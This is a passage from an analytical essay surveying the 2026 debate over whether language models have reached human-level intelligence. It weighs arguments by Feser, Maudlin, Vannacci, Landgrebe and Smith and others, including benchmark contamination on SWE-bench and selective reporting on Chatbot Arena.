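In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, Feser (2026) objects that his opponents never define "cognitive". If it just means "requiring intelligence", he says, their definition of intelligence is circular. He also thinks the definition is too broad, like defining gold as a yellow metal, which would include fool's gold. For Feser, intelligence is the capacity to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason logically from one proposition to another. Skill at mathematics or science follows from this capacity but isn't its essence, which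 is why immaturity or brain damage can block the skill. A reader of his blog pointed out that immaturity and brain damage can block abstract reasoning too.

People can often identify a thing without knowing its essence. They could tell gold from pyrite by weight long before anyone knew what atoms were made of, because gold is nearly four times as dense. Chen and colleagues can likewise use behavior to identify intelligence, provided that a system that only mimics it would fail some of the tests.

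Will Conner, also writing on Daily Nous, thought the charge of anthropocentrism was unfair. People who say that intelligence needs a body don't mean a human one, and many of them count some mollusks as intelligent. They mean that an intelligent being must get feedback from its surroundings and adapt to it, as Hawking did. Conner is right about the charge, but a computer can meet the requirement as he states it. A program that writes code, runs it, reads the error message and tries again is adapting to feedback.

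### From good answers to intelligence

Tim Maudlin, who used the lookup table against Chen and colleagues, accepts that we infer other people's intelligence from their behavior. But he says a good inference uses all the evidence, including what we know about the behavior's origin. We know that other people have human brains and, like us, grew up and went to school. Shoppers can recognize real fruit at a glance, but they shouldn't trust a glance if they know many people have been working hard to make convincing fakes. Maudlin denies favoring humans or even life on Earth, since he would find the inference more plausible for a silicon-based alien that had evolved than for an AI.

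A calculation supports him. Suppose one fake in ten passes a quick look. In a shop where one item in 1,000 is fake, only about one in 10,000 of the items that look real is fake. In a shop where half the items are fake, it is one in 11. The confidence that a quick look justifies depends on how common fakes are, so drawing different conclusions from the same answers by a person and a machine isn't necessarily biased, even by Millière and Rathkopf's definition.

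But a suspicious shopper can cut the fruit open. Knowing that fakes exist is a reason to use a harder test, and that knowledge matters less once the fruit has passed. For a machine that may have memorized its answers, a harder test is to give it a problem nobody has solved before.

Vannacci (2026) makes a different argument in *AI and the human mind*, one of the letters *Nature* published in reply. He argues that people and language models are not comparable because we know how the models work. Engineers built them to predict the next token, and in his view this explains what they write without assuming that they are intelligent, whereas we have no such alternative explanation for human behavior. He doesn't think AGI is impossible, but he says that establishing it would require showing that a system's known mechanism can't fully account for its behavior.

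No machine could meet this requirement, because everything a computer does follows from its mechanism. People might eventually fail it too. If neuroscientists one day explained every human remark by the firing of neurons, nobody would conclude that humans had never been intelligent. The explanation by neurons and the explanation by intelligence would both be true, at different levels of detail, and the same could hold for a language model.

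Vannacci also gives too much weight to what engineers know. In a follow-up essay, *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, he says that a system is complex but not mysterious if we know its architecture and what it was trained to do. Nanda's team knew both about their small clock-arithmetic network, but still had to analyze its inner workings to discover that it added by combining angles. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) accepts that large language models predict the next token but calls this misleading as a complete account. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) makes a comparison with evolution, whose basic goals, survival and reproduction, are simple. Leon Bergen, one of the four San Diego researchers, says of today's models that "we do not understand why we were successful".

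Feser denies that there is any inference to make. He compares AI to stage magic. However good a trick is, we know it isn't real magic, because sleight of hand can't produce real magic. Similarly, he says, computers respond only to the physical properties of symbols and never to their meanings, so better programs produce only more convincing imitations.

The comparison assumes what Feser needs to prove. Everyone agrees that real magic would have to be supernatural, but the dispute is over whether ordinary physical steps can amount to intelligence. Neurons also respond to physical properties, such as voltages and chemicals. Feser needs a separate argument that a brain has something more, and he refers readers to his book for one. A reader asked whether there was anything specific that computers could never *do* for lack of intelligence. If there isn't, Feser, like Searle, has no objection to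 AGI defined by what it can do.

In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Salvaggio (2026) objects that engineers build these systems to pass for thinkers, and that judging a system by the tests used to build it is circular. This is a strong objection to the 73% result, since GPT-4.5 had learned how people sound from vast amounts of human writing. It is much weaker where an answer has to be correct as well as plausible. Salvaggio grants that code either runs or doesn't, and that a machine that acts as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that can.

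### How much test scores prove

Another letter in *Nature* accused Chen and colleagues of mistaking good test scores for general intelligence. In a longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus recall that pigeons learned to sort photographs by whether they showed people, including photographs they hadn't seen before, though nobody credits the pigeons with flexible reasoning. They also cite a study in which people and language models judged the reliability of news sources. The verdicts often matched, but when the evidence was thin, people tended to hold back while the models answered confidently. And they quote an economist's estimate that AI automation will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years.

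The news study is the best of these, because knowing when not to answer is part of doing a job well. The pigeons had one narrow skill, whereas Chen and colleagues argue from a wide range of skills. The productivity estimate depends on how companies use AI as well as how capable it is.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues also dismissed AI's solutions to open problems, arguing that the solutions mostly recombined known techniques. That was a fair description of those found by early 2026, but it doesn't fit October's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which used a new technique.

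Landgrebe and Smith question the scores themselves. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from real software projects, on which the best models scored nearly 80%. A model passes a task if its code passes the project's automated tests. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark after auditing 138 of the tasks and finding serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests rejected correct solutions. Models from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory, a strong sign that those solutions were in the training data.

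The 59.4% figure applies only to the 138 audited tasks. According to OpenAI, its model o3 had not consistently solved these tasks, so flaws were more likely there than in the rest. The 82 flawed tasks make up about 16% of the full set, though the unaudited tasks may contain others. Leaked solutions inflate a model's score, while tests that reject correct code lower it.

Landgrebe and Smith describe similar problems elsewhere. When researchers hid some of the wrong options in multiple-choice questions, some models could guess them, which is hard to do without having seen the questions. On Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous answers, some companies privately tried many versions of a model and published only the best. This inflates scores even if nobody cheats on any one test. If a company tries 20 equally good versions and luck shifts each score with a standard deviation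 of 10 points, the top score will be about 19 points too high on average.

Landgrebe and Smith conclude from this that test scores cannot establish general ability. They concede that it would be "a mistake" to count the flawed tests as support for their thesis, since a flawed test doesn't show that an ability is missing.

Results on SWE-bench Pro, a newer and harder test whose makers tried to limit leaks, count against Landgrebe and Smith's prediction that machines will fail on unfamiliar material, though not conclusively. Landgrebe and Smith report that leading models scored about 23% when the test came out, but they don't mention the later gains. According to OpenAI, the pass rate on the test's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Some of the rise may again come from leaks, since those tasks are public, and OpenAI has now audited this test as well.

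A model's failures can be as misleading about its intelligence as its successes. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) re-examined a well-known test of mathematical reasoning using 20 models, and warns against both trusting leaked tests and concluding too early that models can't reason. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that even the most capable systems will sometimes fail at obvious things, because general intelligence is not a single quantity that rises evenly.

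In the discussion under *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, one participant reported that models could draw a possum but put the label "ear" on its foot. Another replied that this was probably an engineering problem, because companies had trained the parts that handle images separately and attached them later. Brian Leiter, the legal philosopher who runs the blog, said that models decide court cases like law students rather than judges. Models learn from written opinions, which often omit the judges' real reasons, such as political preferences. But a brilliant person who had read only the opinions would make the same mistake, and one reply called it ignorance rather than a lack of intelligence.

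### Recurring moves

Participants often switch between what is possible in principle and what happens in practice. Landgrebe and Smith retreat from a "modal and universal" claim to the "in-practice unobtainability" of the models AGI would need. Maudlin switches in the other direction. His lookup table shows that an unintelligent system could in principle give good answers, and he then says that language models "actually prove" such a system need not be bigger than the visible universe. That follows only if language models are unintelligent, which is what he and Chen disagree about.

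Another response is to redefine intelligence once a machine has succeeded. In *Winter Garden*, Sloan imagines showing the models of 2026 to the researchers who wrote a 2020 paper on an early language model. He is sure they would have said, "This is obviously AGI!" and asks, "Why don't they say that today?" A computer-vision specialist on Leiter Reports admitted that AI had already done things he would once have assumed required human intelligence.

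Quattrociocchi and colleagues make the opposite accusation, that those who announce AGI have weakened the definition. They appeal to Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's 2007 definition, which concerns an agent's ability to achieve goals in a broad range of environments. Some of this dispute is only about words. *Turing cycles* (2026) observes that many people use "AGI" for something close to superintelligence, and that human-level intelligence is a "grab bag of abilities", so the answer to Chen and colleagues' question may be yes in one sense and no in another.

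Dates can help settle such accusations. Block rejected the Turing test in 1981, long before any machine passed it, so a critic who agrees with him today isn't moving the goalposts. A participant on Leiter Reports wrote that there was no evidence that language models could produce original proofs, and "no reason to expect it to appear". Someone who believed this in February but now says that finding proofs never took intelligence has moved the goalposts.

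People on both sides also try to shift the burden of proof, as Vannacci did with a requirement that no machine could meet. Another participant on Leiter Reports argued that "an LLM" may not be a single thing that could have intelligence, since no natural line separates one version or conversation from the next, and concluded that "the burden is really on the authors here". Someone replied, "I had indeed been assuming that LLMs exist". Chen and colleagues do have to support their claim that AGI has arrived, as do those who claim that it is impossible. But one can test what a model does without settling where it ends and the next one begins.

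People on both sides also respond to arguments by questioning their opponents' motives. Johnson quotes Mikhail Belkin as saying that the topic is emotionally charged "because it challenges human exceptionalism". On the other side, the participant who raised the burden of proof suspected that calling AI intelligent reflects the power of a "dominant capitalist class" to move the goalposts, and Quattrociocchi and colleagues link the weaker definitions to commercial incentives. Belkin and his colleagues had also answered the objections one by one, but their passage on bodies is more open to criticism because it partly relies on the word "bias" in place of an argument.

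The accusation of exceptionalism sometimes has some basis. In a review of another article that announced AGI, Downes wrote that the article attributed three "straw man objections" to critics, one of which was belief in human exceptionalism. But he granted that most objections to today's AI do fall under one of the three.

Monroe (2026), in *The AGI Inquisition*, reports growing online attacks, some of them misogynistic, on the work and characters of four skeptics: Olivia Guest, Iris van Rooij, Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender. Guest and van Rooij are among those who claim to have proved that human-like AI cannot be learned, and abuse does not refute their argument. Monroe connects the attacks to OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra, which industry leaders hailed as the start of the age of AGI. He refers readers to the women's social media accounts for examples, but offers no evidence for his claim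 that companies "surely orchestrated" some of the attacks. He also speculates about the attackers' motives, describing them as "true believers" lashing out in desperation.
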